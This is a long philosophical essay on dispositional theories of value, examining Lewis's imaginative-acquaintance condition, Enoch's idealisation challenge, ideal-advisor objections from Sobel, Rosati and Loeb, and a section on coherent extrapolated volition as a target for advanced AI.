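Lewis also appeals to practice when he says that we ignore any possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, and explains this by denying that they could. But here too there is a rival explanation, since we may ignore the possibility only because we trust our responses. A cook weighing flour ignores the possibility that the scales are wrong because she trusts them, even though the weight of the flour does not consist in their reading.

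Svavarsdóttir denies that we ignore it. She offers her example of someone who loves clean surroundings but doubts their value as a challenge to the observation that Lewis's definition was supposed to explain, not as a counterexample to the definition itself. This affects Lewis's demand for a detailed story of a value that we are not disposed to value. The demand is reasonable if someone claims that such cases are possible, but less so if they claim only that people take the possibility seriously. People can take impossible things seriously for a long time, as those who tried to square the circle did. Svavarsdóttir later offers a story, the theological one, but her first challenge does not need it.

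She also finds a puzzle in the method itself. We appeal to value when we want to criticise our own commitments, but the canonical method for finding out what has value relies on responses of the kind that our commitments produce. For example, someone who has been devoted to cleanliness for twenty years may ask whether it deserves so much of her Saturday. When she imagines a spotless kitchen to find out, that devotion will shape what she feels.

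If value is independent of her responses, this exercise looks like a biased way to detect it. On a dispositional theory, there is no independent value for the bias to hide, but it is less obvious how the exercise could count as criticism of her devotion. Svavarsdóttir thinks the theory meets both demands surprisingly well, provided that its supporters correctly explain why we raise questions of value.

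### Tasting the option as it is

Sobel offers a rationale that he says Enoch overlooked. Suppose you want to find out which flavour of ice cream you like best. A careful tester would have you cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you were about equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case toothpaste had spoiled the first one. These precautions are meant to give you an accurate impression of what eating each flavour is like. They cannot be a way of steering you to an answer she already had, because she could take them all under double-blind conditions, with no idea which flavour would win.

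The same purpose explains why a theory of someone's good should refer to informed desires. There is already a non-evaluative fact about what it would be like to live alone for thirty years, and full acquaintance makes that fact clear to the person responding. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as falsely imagined. For example, a man who pictures living alone as quiet Sundays wants something that is not much like solitude.

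He says this is why Lewis requires accurate imagination rather than knowledge of every truth. Many truths would not improve one's sense of what it would be like to live out an option.

This answers at least the watch argument's charge that improvement would have no target. The watch example contains only the time and the reading, so if the reading determines what time it is, the watch has nothing to be accurate about. Sobel's account contains the option, the response and the value, so the response can be based on an accurate impression of the option even if there is no independent value for it to match.

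But a reason to be accurate is not by itself a reason to discount inaccurate responses. When a couple name a baby, their choice makes it the baby's name, and there is no correct name for them to discover. Before choosing, they still have good reason to say the name aloud with the surname. If they forget and the result is comical, it is still the child's name, even though more information would have led to a better choice. Someone could likewise hold that our present desires settle what is valuable, while agreeing that it would be wise to have better-informed ones.

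To close this gap, Sobel claims that misinformed desires are not really for their objects. He admits that in an ordinary sense they are, but he means that they do not respond to the object's true nature, and that this gives a subjectivist a principled reason to set them apart. It is a good reason, and it would be strange to prefer the desires that fit their objects worse. But it is stronger when someone has a false picture of the object than when she has hardly any picture, as when a person has read a few accurate facts about village life and mildly approves of it. Sobel would say that she is missing information, because he counts an accurate impression of what an option would be like among the relevant facts. Even so, it is not obvious that her approval is directed at something other than village life.

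An anonymous referee for Sobel's article raised a different doubt about the example. A person tasting ice cream already wants a flavour that she will enjoy, so the tasting may only tell her how to get what she wanted. In that case, the tasting discovers which flavour she enjoys most, just as looking at a watch discovers the time. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot press this point, because Enoch thinks that singling out a person's basic desires, and counting only information about how to satisfy them, needs a rationale just as much as idealising does. That may prevent Enoch from using the objection, but other critics could still make it. The difficulty matters more for solitude or courage, where there is no agreed aim like enjoyment for the imagining to serve. Sobel acknowledges that extending subjectivism beyond matters of taste is more contentious, and he offers the ice cream example only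 to show that a procedure can have a point without being rigged.

A good response also requires more than accuracy. A man might imagine solitude correctly on the evening after a funeral and find the idea unbearable, yet we would advise him to think about it again in a month. Dorsey complains that critics and defenders alike have missed how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. Improving someone's picture of a thing seems different from improving the state in which she responds to it, and Lewis's condition concerns only her acquaintance with the thing.

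Sobel's rationale also fits Lewis imperfectly, because Sobel defends theories of well-being that appeal to what a person would want, whereas Lewis appeals to what we would desire to desire. If the point is to have an accurate impression of whatever the attitude is about, Joan should imagine what it would be like to want her neighbours' company as well as to have it. Someone who wants company may be restless whenever the street is empty. Lewis could easily add this to the condition, but he would still need a separate reason for preferring second-order desires. Sobel mentions Michael Smith's argument that theories of this broad kind have no good reason to prefer second-order desires to whichever desire is strongest.

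Another mismatch is that Sobel takes Lewis to require "completely accurate powers of imagination", not just the fullest acquaintance possible for us. People who can hardly imagine how animals suffer might meet the second standard but fall far short of the first. Sobel says an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot promise an accurate forecast, so his defence gives these people's responses little authority, even if Lewis's wording implies otherwise.

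Enoch was not persuaded, and he published a rejoinder under the title *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Colours and jokes

Jurjako's main reply takes up the comparison with colour. There are scientific reasons to doubt that colours are simply properties of surfaces. The hues we see form a circle, in which red shades through orange into yellow and eventually back to red, whereas wavelengths of light lie along a line. Different mixtures of wavelengths can also look identical. Some philosophers still think colours are objective, but Jurjako needs to assume only that a response-dependent theory of colour is respectable.

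Suppose a woman sees a car at night under sodium lamps, which distort how its colour looks, and decides to wait for daylight before judging. She believes that colour is simply there in the paint. Later she reads about colour vision and comes to believe that being red is a matter of looking red to normal observers in good conditions. She still has no less reason to wait for daylight, because her reason requires only that the colour not depend on how the car happens to look tonight. That can be true even if the colour depends on how observers respond in good conditions.

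Jurjako concludes that Enoch illegitimately infers a claim about what exists from a claim about method. If we improve a procedure in order to get something right, that thing must be independent of this use of the procedure, but it does not follow that it must be independent of our responses altogether. We can think that Joan's first impression of village life might be wrong without thinking that the value of village life would survive any change in human dispositions.

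He makes a similar point with an example from Crispin Wright. A politician's quip to a heckler may seem funny to someone who misheard the question. If the joke depended on an ambiguity that was not there, the quip is not funny, even though that person laughed. Few people think that things are funny independently of what amuses us, yet we readily correct our amusement in this way. If correcting a response always presupposed a fact independent of our responses, then whether something is funny would be such a fact too. Jurjako suggests that all these practices presuppose a difference between appearance and reality, and so we idealise to avoid error. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* likewise treats allowing for mistakes about what to value as a key aim of idealising, though this aim does not settle which idealisation to choose.

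The colour reply is strong against the general claim that a dispositional theorist can never speak of getting things right. It does less to explain why the definition of value should mention imaginative acquaintance, since the definition that mentions two glasses of wine would also distinguish appearance from reality. In the case of colour, Jurjako suggests that colour vision helped our ancestors to recognise food, mates and other objects, most reliably by daylight, so daylight is a natural choice for the normal condition. There does not seem to be a comparable reason to treat our responses to thirty imagined years in a monastery as the standard for monasteries.

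The joke better shows the kind of error at issue. The man who misheard was amused by an exchange that never took place, much as the man who pictured quiet Sundays wanted a life that solitude would not give him. So Jurjako's examples show that we can legitimately correct a response without appealing to an independent value, and Sobel gives a reason to correct it by improving our grasp of the thing itself. Together, the two replies defend Lewis better than either does alone.

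### The option of revising the concept

Enoch exempts revisionary theories from his main conclusion. A revisionary theorist admits that ordinary talk of value presupposes independent facts, denies that there are any, and proposes a replacement that keeps the parts of the practice worth keeping. She can require imaginative acquaintance because careful imagining is one of those parts. The believers' reason for trusting prophets would no longer be a problem for her, since she openly rejects it. Enoch still denies her the explanation that works for the watch, but he concedes that she is in a stronger position than a theorist who claims to describe what we already mean.

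Lewis may not be able to accept this concession. Sobel lists him among those who offered their theories in a revisionary spirit, but Lewis also presents his definition as analytic. If he is describing our existing concept, Enoch's argument from practice applies to him. If he is proposing a reform, he can no longer treat the way we investigate values as straightforward evidence for his definition, because he has admitted that the investigators had something else in mind. Svavarsdóttir recommended reform on other grounds, and Enoch's concession gives her a further reason for it.

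Sun also argues that we should not revise a way of talking so that it undermines our reasons for taking part in it. On Sun's view, we have a concept of moral reasons because some things strike us as mattering whatever our concerns happen to be. A revised concept that made such reasons depend on our minds would no longer express this, and we might as well give it up. Attila Tanyi, another of Jurjako's critics, makes a related point about the comparison with colour. Little changes when we revise our view of colours, but reasons might lose their authority altogether if we revised our view of them. Jurjako replies that people would probably carry on, because rules about how to treat one another have clear advantages for social creatures and most of us will usually find it reasonable to follow them. He calls this a hunch and says he knows of no studies that test it.

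The worry is less pressing for many of the things Lewis calls values. Joan could stop believing that neighbourliness matters independently of human concerns and still very much want to know whether she would want to want it.

### An instrument or part of the value

Suppose the man who values solitude imagines it as fully as anyone can and still values it. Then, in a well-conducted survey, nearly all former hermits say they came to think the life worthless. If value is independent of our responses, as Enoch supposes we ordinarily assume, the man's imagining and the survey are conflicting evidence, and the survey might be the better evidence. Even full acquaintance could mislead him, and someone who is bad at imagining might judge just as well from other evidence.

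A realist may still think that imagination is our best way of discovering some values, particularly those that depend on what an experience is like. She then needs a reason to trust it, which is not easy to find. We cannot check it by observing value directly, and many of the judgements we might check it against came from earlier imagining.

On Lewis's theory, the survey could still show that the man had imagined less than he thought, or that other people respond differently and he should not speak for them. If he ruled out both possibilities, the hermits could not show that he was mistaken. Imaginative acquaintance would be part of what it is for solitude to be a value for him, and no other evidence could overrule his response under it. Before imagining solitude, he could still have learned from Svavarsdóttir's oracle, or perhaps from someone who knew him well, how he would respond.

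On Sobel's rationale, imagination matters only because it gives a person an accurate impression of what an option would be like. Anything else that gave her the same impression would do equally well. In the pineapple case, she could taste the fruit instead of imagining it.

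## Whether one mind could be fully acquainted with rival ways of living

Someone who tries pineapple is much the same person afterwards, so she can then try a mango and say which she prefers. Lives are harder to compare, because living one changes the person. In the 1990s David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb argued, partly for this reason, that no single subject could be fully acquainted with everything a person might choose between. They were mainly attacking full-information accounts of a person's good, on which what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her, often called her ideal advisor, would want for her. Lewis requires acquaintance with one possible value, not with whole lives, so some of their arguments may not apply to him.

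### From one drug to every possible life

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how a series of reasonable amendments leads to a requirement that may seem odd, that an advisor must have lived other lives. Suppose we say that a thing is good for me if I desire it. I might desire a drug because I do not know what it will do to me in ten years, so we add that I must have full information about the drug and its consequences. Many philosophers add that I must know about the alternatives too, although Shemmer is not sure they are right. I must also be able to understand the information. And if I am choosing between two films, I need to know how each would affect me, which Shemmer thinks only someone who has seen them could know. Applied to a person's good as a whole, these conditions require an advisor who has experienced every life open to that person.

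Railton asks for vivid knowledge but does not say that his idealised subject has lived anyone else's life. His critics doubt that anyone could know a very different life so vividly without living it or doing something close to that.

### Sympathetic attention and resolute obtuseness

In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Rosati considers a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Suppose Ruth, at twenty-five, could choose either life. If she cultivates her sympathy, she will notice when a colleague's laugh is forced, and she will spend many evenings on the phone with people in trouble. If she stifles it, she will say what she thinks and sleep well, but she will not notice when her remarks are met with silence.

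Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, explains why Ruth's choice is unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Someone who chooses liquorice ends up with the same tastes she would have had if she had chosen peach. But Ruth is choosing which sensibilities to have, and she needs those sensibilities to appreciate the life that goes with them. An attentive person who tries to imagine the obtuse life will tend to imagine ignoring the silence, which is very different from failing to hear it. An obtuse person will probably picture the attentive life as a lot of fuss.

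An advisor who fully appreciated two rival ways of living would have to be able to take on the sensibility of either one completely. Rosati thinks anyone so changeable would have no independent personality on which to base a preference between them.

Norlin doubts that she has shown such an advisor to be impossible. He thinks she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. A novelist can write an attentive character and an obtuse one, both convincingly, and still have a view about which of them has the better life. But novelists spend their working lives paying attention to people, and their view probably reflects that. The advisor may also have a character of her own, but then it will probably favour one of the lives from the start. If she has none, it is hard to see where her preference would come from.

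It matters here that the advisor's character favours one side, because Ruth is deciding what her own character will be. In most choices it would not matter, since the advisor is a better-informed version of Ruth, and Ruth's character should presumably count. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related objection from Rosati by including a person's ideals among her motives. If Ruth already admires attentive people, her advisor can inherit that admiration and use it to decide. This will not help if Ruth has no such ideal, or if she admires both her tactful grandmother and her blunt uncle.

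Rosati also argues that even a coherent advisor might lack authority over the person she advises. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her advisor must feel for them, but the woman lacks empathy and may not care what somebody with empathy would want. This objection relies on internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that nothing can intrinsically benefit someone unless she can care about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for internalism and finds that none succeeds. Beaulieu replies that full information would change a person in beneficial ways, though he needs a standard of benefit that does not come from the changed person's preferences. Shemmer reports that Rosati allows that we can accept the authority of a fully informed standpoint if it addresses the concerns that made us look for one.

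### By report, in sequence, or with amnesia

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable, though he later defended idealisation against Enoch. Much of the 1994 argument is about how an advisor could come to know the lives she has to compare.

She might rely on reports, but Sobel thinks that only someone who has experienced certain lives can evaluate them, a claim close to L. A. Paul's later work on transformative experience. If he is right, even a complete description of the obtuse life would leave out something the advisor needs. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, Anton Tupa denied this in a 2006 doctoral thesis. Tupa thought an advisor could assess a life without adopting its point of view, and he doubted that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important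 sense". His view is plausible for Lonnie and his clear liquids, but a defender of Lewis can hardly accept it in general, because it would remove the main reason for requiring imagination.

Alternatively, the advisor might live the lives one after another and remember each, but her memories would alter the later lives. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination. If all the lives include 1963, the news will shock her the first time, and after that she will expect it. A life that depends on ignorance is even harder to sample. Someone who has already been a physicist, a gambler and a nun cannot find out what it is like to grow up in a village and never wonder about living anywhere else.

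The version Sobel finds most plausible therefore gives the advisor amnesia. She forgets everything before each life, lives it as its owner would, and recovers all her memories at the end. According to a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel sees two difficulties with this. First, once her memories return, the advisor will look back on each life from a perspective shaped by all the others, and remembering a life that way could be very different from living it. She would remember how easy the obtuse life felt, but also, from other lives, how it felt to have obtuse friends. Second, the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but an advisor who could stay sane might be too unlike Ruth to set a standard for her.

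The worry about madness is the weaker of the two. Nobody knows what these conditions would do to a human mind, and Gwern dismisses the idea as anthropomorphism. But making the advisor more resilient would not restore the perspective from which she lived the obtuse life.

Even if an advisor managed all this, we would still have to decide which Ruth to inform, since Ruth at twenty-five and Ruth at sixty might give different advice after learning the same things. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Campbell adds that if we choose Ruth at the end of her life, because she has seen the most by then, her life could end in many ways, so there are many possible advisors. He also quotes J. David Velleman's observation that nobody could know everything without large changes to her mind, and that any of several changes would be enough. Each might leave her with different desires. Sobel's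 last objection is that an advisor used to perfect knowledge might think her actual counterpart better off dead, just as some of us might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury.

Loeb's objections, in "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995), are more practical. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and repeated exposure to the same material could make the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Her judgement might also change with each new piece of information. We could restrict her to the science of her own day, but then what is good for a person would depend, implausibly, on when she was born. Gwern answers that these are problems for human beings and not for sufficiently powerful agents. That is a fair reply about time but a less convincing one about boredom, because a mind that could live many lives without tiring of any of them might be a poor guide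 for Ruth, who tires of most things within a year.

Gwern also thinks Sobel's argument depends on the judge never making a mistake. Without that assumption, an advisor who has sampled lives imperfectly may still be very useful. One commenter on the summary points out that it is not hard to choose between a day with a good book and a day of beatings from angry baboons. This is a good reply if the advisor only helps us find out what is good for someone. But if her verdict is what makes something good for that person, an imperfect verdict can count as close to perfect only if there is a perfect one, at least hypothetically.

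### Comparing lives like ice creams

Campbell gives his ideal judge an easier question than Railton does. She ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside. She can enter any life, forget herself while she is in it, and afterwards recall accurately how each moment felt. She then compares the lives two at a time, as often as she likes. In each comparison, a life gets two points if she finds it more satisfying, none if she finds it less satisfying, and one if she cannot tell the difference.

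The points help with near-ties. Suppose the judge cannot tell which of X and Y is more satisfying, or which of Y and Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. Then X gets three points, Y two and Z one. X finishes ahead of Y only because Z was included, since X and Y would have tied if they were the only lives available. That is reasonable if satisfaction is a fact that the judge detects imperfectly, because the comparisons with Z are indirect evidence that X is more satisfying than Y. It is harder to justify if her preferences are what make one life better than another.

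Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate both a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, and we still compare them. This is a good answer to the version of the objection that Shemmer accepts, which says the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view simultaneously, because she could occupy them in turn and remember them.

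It does not solve Rosati's problem about the advisor's character. Campbell can set that problem aside because he thinks each experience already contains its satisfaction, so any competent judge who had the same experiences would rank them roughly the same way. He grants that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that the demand for a settled perspective seems to apply more to judgements that determine value. Ruth could learn from his judge that the obtuse life would feel better and still want to know whether it was the better life.

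### An agent who already knows what she will do

In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues that full information would also interfere with deliberation. He criticizes theories of reasons like Michael Smith's, on which what someone has most reason to do depends on what a perfectly rational and omniscient version of her would do or advise. An omniscient agent must know every future event, including her own actions, but it seems pointless for her to deliberate about whether to do something she already knows she will do.

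Baker recognises that this principle is too broad, since people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. A woman who has decided to mow the lawn knows that she will mow it, and this knowledge does not make her deliberation pointless. So he restricts the principle to knowledge from other sources, such as brain scans, psychological laws or an oracle. He also restricts it to certainty, because someone who is merely confident that she will not finish a paper without a deadline can still sensibly consider whether to finish it. An omniscient agent would be certain, from such sources, of everything she was going to do, so she could never rationally deliberate. Baker concludes that no agent could be both omniscient and perfectly rational, because a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.

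Sobel and Rosati doubt that an advisor could acquire all the information. Baker instead argues that some of the activities that make up deliberation, once perfected, prevent others. He does not extend his argument to theories of a person's good. A variant might apply to an advisor who had to decide what to recommend when she already knew, from a scan of her own brain, what she would say. It does not obviously apply to an advisor who only has to *want* something for somebody, because wanting need not result from deliberation. Lewis's theory seems safe from the objection for the same reason, and it does not require omniscience. Joan has to find out what she desires to desire, and she can do that even if her brother has correctly predicted the answer.

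### One value at a time

Lewis's schematic definition requires us to respond only to the candidate value itself. To find out whether sympathetic attention is a value, Ruth has to imagine being attentive as thoroughly as she can and see whether she desires to desire it. She does not need to experience ten thousand lives, or even one whole life. On another day she can do the same for the untroubled frankness of the obtuse life. Both may be values, since a person can desire to desire two things that exclude each other.

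Much of the case against ideal advisors therefore doesn't apply to Lewis's theory. He also requires only the fullest acquaintance possible for us, so if no adult can fully recover the outlook of someone who has never wondered about other places, he requires only as much acquaintance with it as an adult can achieve.

But some of Rosati's argument carries over. Ruth has to imagine obtuseness from the inside, and to the extent that she succeeds, she will temporarily see things as an obtuse person does. Obtuse people may not want to be different. If we count her response while she is imagining, she may approve of obtuseness only because she has set aside the sympathy that would have made her object. Counting her later response is also a problem, because she grasps obtuseness less fully once her sympathy has returned. Sobel's advisor has the same difficulty when her memories come back.

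Lewis could reply that imagining a frame of mind is not the same as being in it. A sober person can imagine being drunk, and her sober response to drunkenness is the one we would want to know. This is probably right for most values, and it is a reason to require imagination instead of experience. The reply is less satisfactory when a person's ordinary outlook prevents her from imagining the thing well. Ruth may have to give up something she needs for judging obtuseness in order to imagine it, whereas Joan can imagine village life without any such loss.

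The problem of too many voices also returns, because Ruth's dispositions at twenty-five may differ from those she has at sixty. Lewis already allows that different people might respond differently under ideal conditions, and he could say the same about one person at different times. But then Ruth could not say at sixty that she had been wrong at twenty-five, provided she had imagined the thing as fully as possible both times.

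### Comparing two values

Ruth still has to decide how to live, and she cannot be both attentive and obtuse. Lewis leaves such decisions to the balancing of values, but he offered no theory of how to balance them. This keeps his definition simple, but people who have found that two things are values often need to know which is more valuable. A dispositional theorist would presumably say that the more valuable thing is the one we would value more under ideal conditions, which would then have to include acquaintance with both.

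One person can fully imagine both sides of many pairs without much difficulty. Joan can compare being known by her neighbours with having a short commute, because imagining one does not weaken her grasp of the other, and she can go back and forth until her response settles. Campbell's reply about chocolate and strawberry is adequate for such cases. It may not work for attention and obtuseness, or for religious faith and doubt. Ruth might care more about whichever of attention and frankness she had just imagined, however many times she repeated the exercise.

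She could try to compare how strongly she desired each when she was best acquainted with it. But the two desires would belong to different states of mind, and it is unclear what scale would measure both. crazy88 and the co-author notice the same problem for a person's idealised selves at different times, and liken it to the old difficulty of comparing how well off two people are.

It is hard to judge even one value without comparing it with something else. Joan had to imagine her flat as well as the village, and Ruth needs some idea of life without sympathetic attention to know what that attention contributes. But a rough contrast is probably enough, and nobody has to be fully acquainted with every rival to judge one thing.

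### Asking for less

Norlin suggests that a theorist who appeals to informed desires can require less information. If "full information" means everything a person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, the advisor does not have to be a chameleon. He thinks Rosati might accept such an account, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin also warns against assuming that limiting the information makes a theory relativist, since people with limited information might all respond alike and people with full information might differ.

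Lewis's standard is already limited in this way, but a poor imagination can lower it. If Ruth chooses to be obtuse and by forty can hardly imagine sympathy, her low opinion of it may count as correct. We could ask what she would think after practising sympathy, but the practice would make her more sympathetic, and we would again have to decide which of her responses counts. If the limit is the information *available* to her, Loeb's complaint about the science of one's own day applies.

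Another option, proposed by torekp, a commenter on Gwern's summary, is to treat two lives as incomparable if some of a person's well-informed counterparts recommend one and others recommend the other. A good definition of baldness should not sort every head sharply into bald or not bald, and torekp thinks a theory of well-being can similarly leave some lives unranked.

Campbell would say that many such cases are near-ties. In his example, an hour spent playing catch with one's son and a good Thai meal may seem impossible to compare. But if the meal gets worse, first with a hair in the dish, then with a huffy waiter and too much spice, the game of catch eventually becomes clearly more satisfying. If the two had been exactly equal, the hair alone should have been enough to make catch the better option. A slightly higher salary in the obtuse life would not settle Ruth's choice either, which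 suggests that the two lives are not exactly equal in value, though they might be roughly equal.

It therefore seems reasonable to call the two lives open to Ruth incomparable, but the theory would then give no grounds for criticising her whichever she chose. That is tolerable when both lives are decent, but on torekp's proposal a few eccentric counterparts could also make a dreadful life incomparable with a good one. And if well-informed counterparts disagreed about most large decisions, the theory would mainly rank lives in cases where people did not need help choosing.

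### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and the co-author suggest dividing the acquaintance among several versions of the person. They are discussing coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act on the wishes that converged. To do this, it might first have to work out what each individual would want under those conditions, which would require something very like an ideal advisor for each of us.

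In one model, which draws on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, a computer simulates many versions of Ruth, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions vote and make trades in a parliament. An attentive version of Ruth might agree to blunt speech at work in return for a weekly visit to her mother. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia, and the voting combines views that would otherwise conflict.

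The post lists several drawbacks of its proposal. No member can compare her life with all the others, so she may overrate or underrate parts of it. Somebody has to choose the members, and if most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her mad, choosing them at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". We might have moral responsibilities to such accurate simulations of people. It is also unclear whether the members would be any less likely than Sobel's advisor to think the actual Ruth better off dead.

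A dispositional theorist has a further reason for caution, because Lewis defines value by what we would desire to desire, and the parliament's decision need not match what any of its members desires to desire. The decision would also depend on the voting rule and the number of seats, which have nothing to do with how well anyone has imagined anything. The LessWrong post avoids this difficulty by offering the model as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is valuable for a person, and not as a definition of it. In that role the parliament simulates imaginative acquaintance and can be wrong about what is valuable for her, so something other than the vote has to determine what is.

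*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, objects that extrapolated volition still requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes holding AI to accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules instead, because almost any set of goals depends on them. These standards are easier to check, but they would not tell Ruth how to live. The paper leaves such questions to pluralism.

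In a comment on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky says he wants a procedure that a machine could at least approximate. A chess program can search for moves that lead to a win once winning is defined, but it can't use an instruction to make good moves. He would have the AI model how a person decides, then replace the beliefs in that model with its own more accurate ones. If she reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the AI can tell that she would want water. He expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and suspects that adding knowledge to it would not be enough to produce coherent advice. The bleach case is easy because learning what is in the glass does not change what she wants to drink. But learning what sympathy is like might change what Ruth wants, and the AI would need another rule for deciding which of her wants to follow.

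## Whether "full" and "vivid" can be defined without assuming what is valuable

Lewis asks people to imagine one possible value at a time, so he mostly avoids the problem of comparing whole lives. He still has to say when someone has imagined a thing fully. Suppose Martin has read a leaflet about giving a kidney to a stranger and is mildly in favour, but wonders whether it is a value. On Lewis's theory, he should imagine giving the kidney as fully as he can and then see whether he desires to desire it. Martin could fairly ask what he should imagine, in how much detail and from whose point of view. If the answer is "whatever would make you value it if it really is a value", he has learned nothing, but a more specific answer may favour one side of the question of whether giving the kidney is a value.

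### The triviality trap

According to the encyclopedia article *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. He used it for concepts like red, for which we can know an "if and only if" claim (a biconditional) a priori, like the one about yellow lemons. Such a claim is informative only if we can describe the favourable conditions independently of which things are red, for example as "daylight at a moderate distance". If we describe them as "conditions in which red things look red and nothing else does", the biconditional is still true but uninformative. Similarly, a number is prime if and only if a careful person would judge it prime in conditions where she gets primes right, but this doesn't show that primes depend on our judgements.

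A theory of value can become trivial in the same way. Let *C* be whatever conditions would make us value all the valuable things and nothing else. Then *x* is valuable if and only if we would value *x* in *C*. This is compatible with every theory of value, including one on which values do not depend on us at all. In *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, Lillehammer (1999) therefore requires that the favourable circumstances not be "cashed out trivially" as those that lead us to endorse ends we have independent reason to pursue.

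Philosophers can easily drift into the trivial version one case at a time, even if few would state it outright. Suppose a man reports that he has imagined humiliating a stranger, including the stranger's shame, and that he still wants to want it. A defender of Lewis may reply that he can't really have imagined it. He may have pictured the shame only as a red face, but the defender needs some way to check this without relying on his verdict. She could ask him what the stranger would be thinking on the bus home, or why the stranger would avoid that street for a month. If his approval of causing the shame is the only evidence that he failed to imagine it, "fully" has come to mean "in such a way that one disapproves".

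Lillehammer's account of ordinary thinking helps explain the temptation. He distinguishes conditions of circumstance from conditions of content. If someone wants to set fire to his house because he wrongly thinks it is empty, or because he has been brainwashed, we discount the desire because of the circumstances in which he has it. If he wants to devote his life to collecting saucers of mud, we may discount the desire because of what it is for. We use each kind of condition to work out the other. An employee who has screamed at her boss may ask whether she would have done it if she had been less tired. She may also notice that she always screams at people when she is tired, and conclude that tiredness is a bad state for making decisions.

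Lillehammer gave about fifty people cases in which the two kinds of condition conflict, and found some evidence that they treated content as more fundamental. They thought that even someone in favourable circumstances might endorse the wrong ends. He sets the result aside, and the survey was small and informal. But if people do think this way, a dispositional theorist can use only the circumstances from ordinary practice to specify her conditions. If she let content count in its own right, some things would have or lack value regardless of how anyone responded. Lillehammer is discussing reasons for action, and he concludes that dispositional theories of such reasons are viable only as revisions of ordinary thought.

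### Johnston's alternative

In a note to the 1989 symposium, Smith says the three contributors had talked so much that they sometimes could not tell whose idea was whose, but that they still did not fully agree. Among other things, they disagreed about the ideal condition, and Johnston doubted that imaginative acquaintance was the right one.

The example of the man who imagines solitude accurately on the evening after a funeral already gives the doubt some support. Sometimes the imagining itself spoils the response. Someone who imagines a famine in detail for a week may end up numb, and Lewis would have to count that response if the acquaintance was full.

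On Johnston's alternative, something is a value if and only if there is substantive reason to value it. Substantive reasoning is meant to do more than find means to ends or keep a person's attitudes consistent. The man with the saucers of mud may collect them efficiently and have no desire that conflicts with doing so, but we could still use substantive reason to ask whether mud is worth collecting. The ideal subject would be someone who responds well to reasons of this kind, and imagining things vividly would be one way to become such a person.

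Suppose Martin watches a film of a kidney operation and recoils at the sight of the inside of a body. Most people would tell him, plausibly, that how his insides look is no reason against donating a kidney, although the danger of living with only one is. Johnston's account lets him agree. To agree, Lewis would have to find a fault in how Martin imagined the operation, and there may be none.

But Johnston gives up Lewis's reduction of value to desire and imagination, both of which a materialist already believes in. Substantive reasons to value something are about as puzzling as values, so appealing to them is unlikely to help us understand how there could be values in a world of atoms and desires. It also becomes unclear how much our responses contribute to the explanation. If there are reasons to value kidney donation before anybody responds to it, the ideal subject seems to be detecting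 something that is already there. Lillehammer raises a related question about what makes favourable circumstances favourable. If their authority depends on how we would respond to them in favourable circumstances, the account is circular, and if it does not, something normative is independent of our responses.

A circular account can still be informative. Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of 'Good' and the Good of Circular Definitions*, defends such accounts by discussing the view that something has value if and only if it is a fitting target of attitudes, with good things being fitting targets of positive attitudes. That view at least relates two ideas that we might have thought were separate. Johnston's account likewise implies that people who disagree about the value of kidney donation are disagreeing about the reasons for favouring it, not about its popularity. The biconditional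 about primes has no comparable use. But Martin can use Johnston's account to decide how to imagine the operation only if he can already recognise a good reason, which the method Lewis offered him did not require.

### One operation, three presentations

Lewis needs a neutral account of full acquaintance to keep the reduction. Velleman's argument against Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988) suggests there is no such account. In Brandt's test, a person represents the facts to himself repeatedly and vividly, but he has to do so in some medium and style. The same facts can be vivid in words or pictures, and in clinical or intimate language, and these move people differently. Nothing in the facts makes one presentation the full one. So until somebody chooses a way of representing the facts, there may be no such thing as what a person would desire if he represented them vividly.

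Suppose Martin's hospital gives him three accounts of one kidney donation. He first opens a surgeon's diagram showing four small incisions and a clip on the renal artery. He admires how neat it is and feels calm about the idea. Next he watches a film of the operation, in which a gloved hand draws out a kidney that has turned grey. He feels sick and wants nothing to do with it. Then he reads the donor's diary. Her shoulder hurts from the gas the surgeons used to inflate her abdomen, and she is cross that she can't pick up her daughter. In the seventh week she gets a card from a man she will never meet, who has been swimming for the first time in years. Martin now wishes he were the sort of person who would do this.

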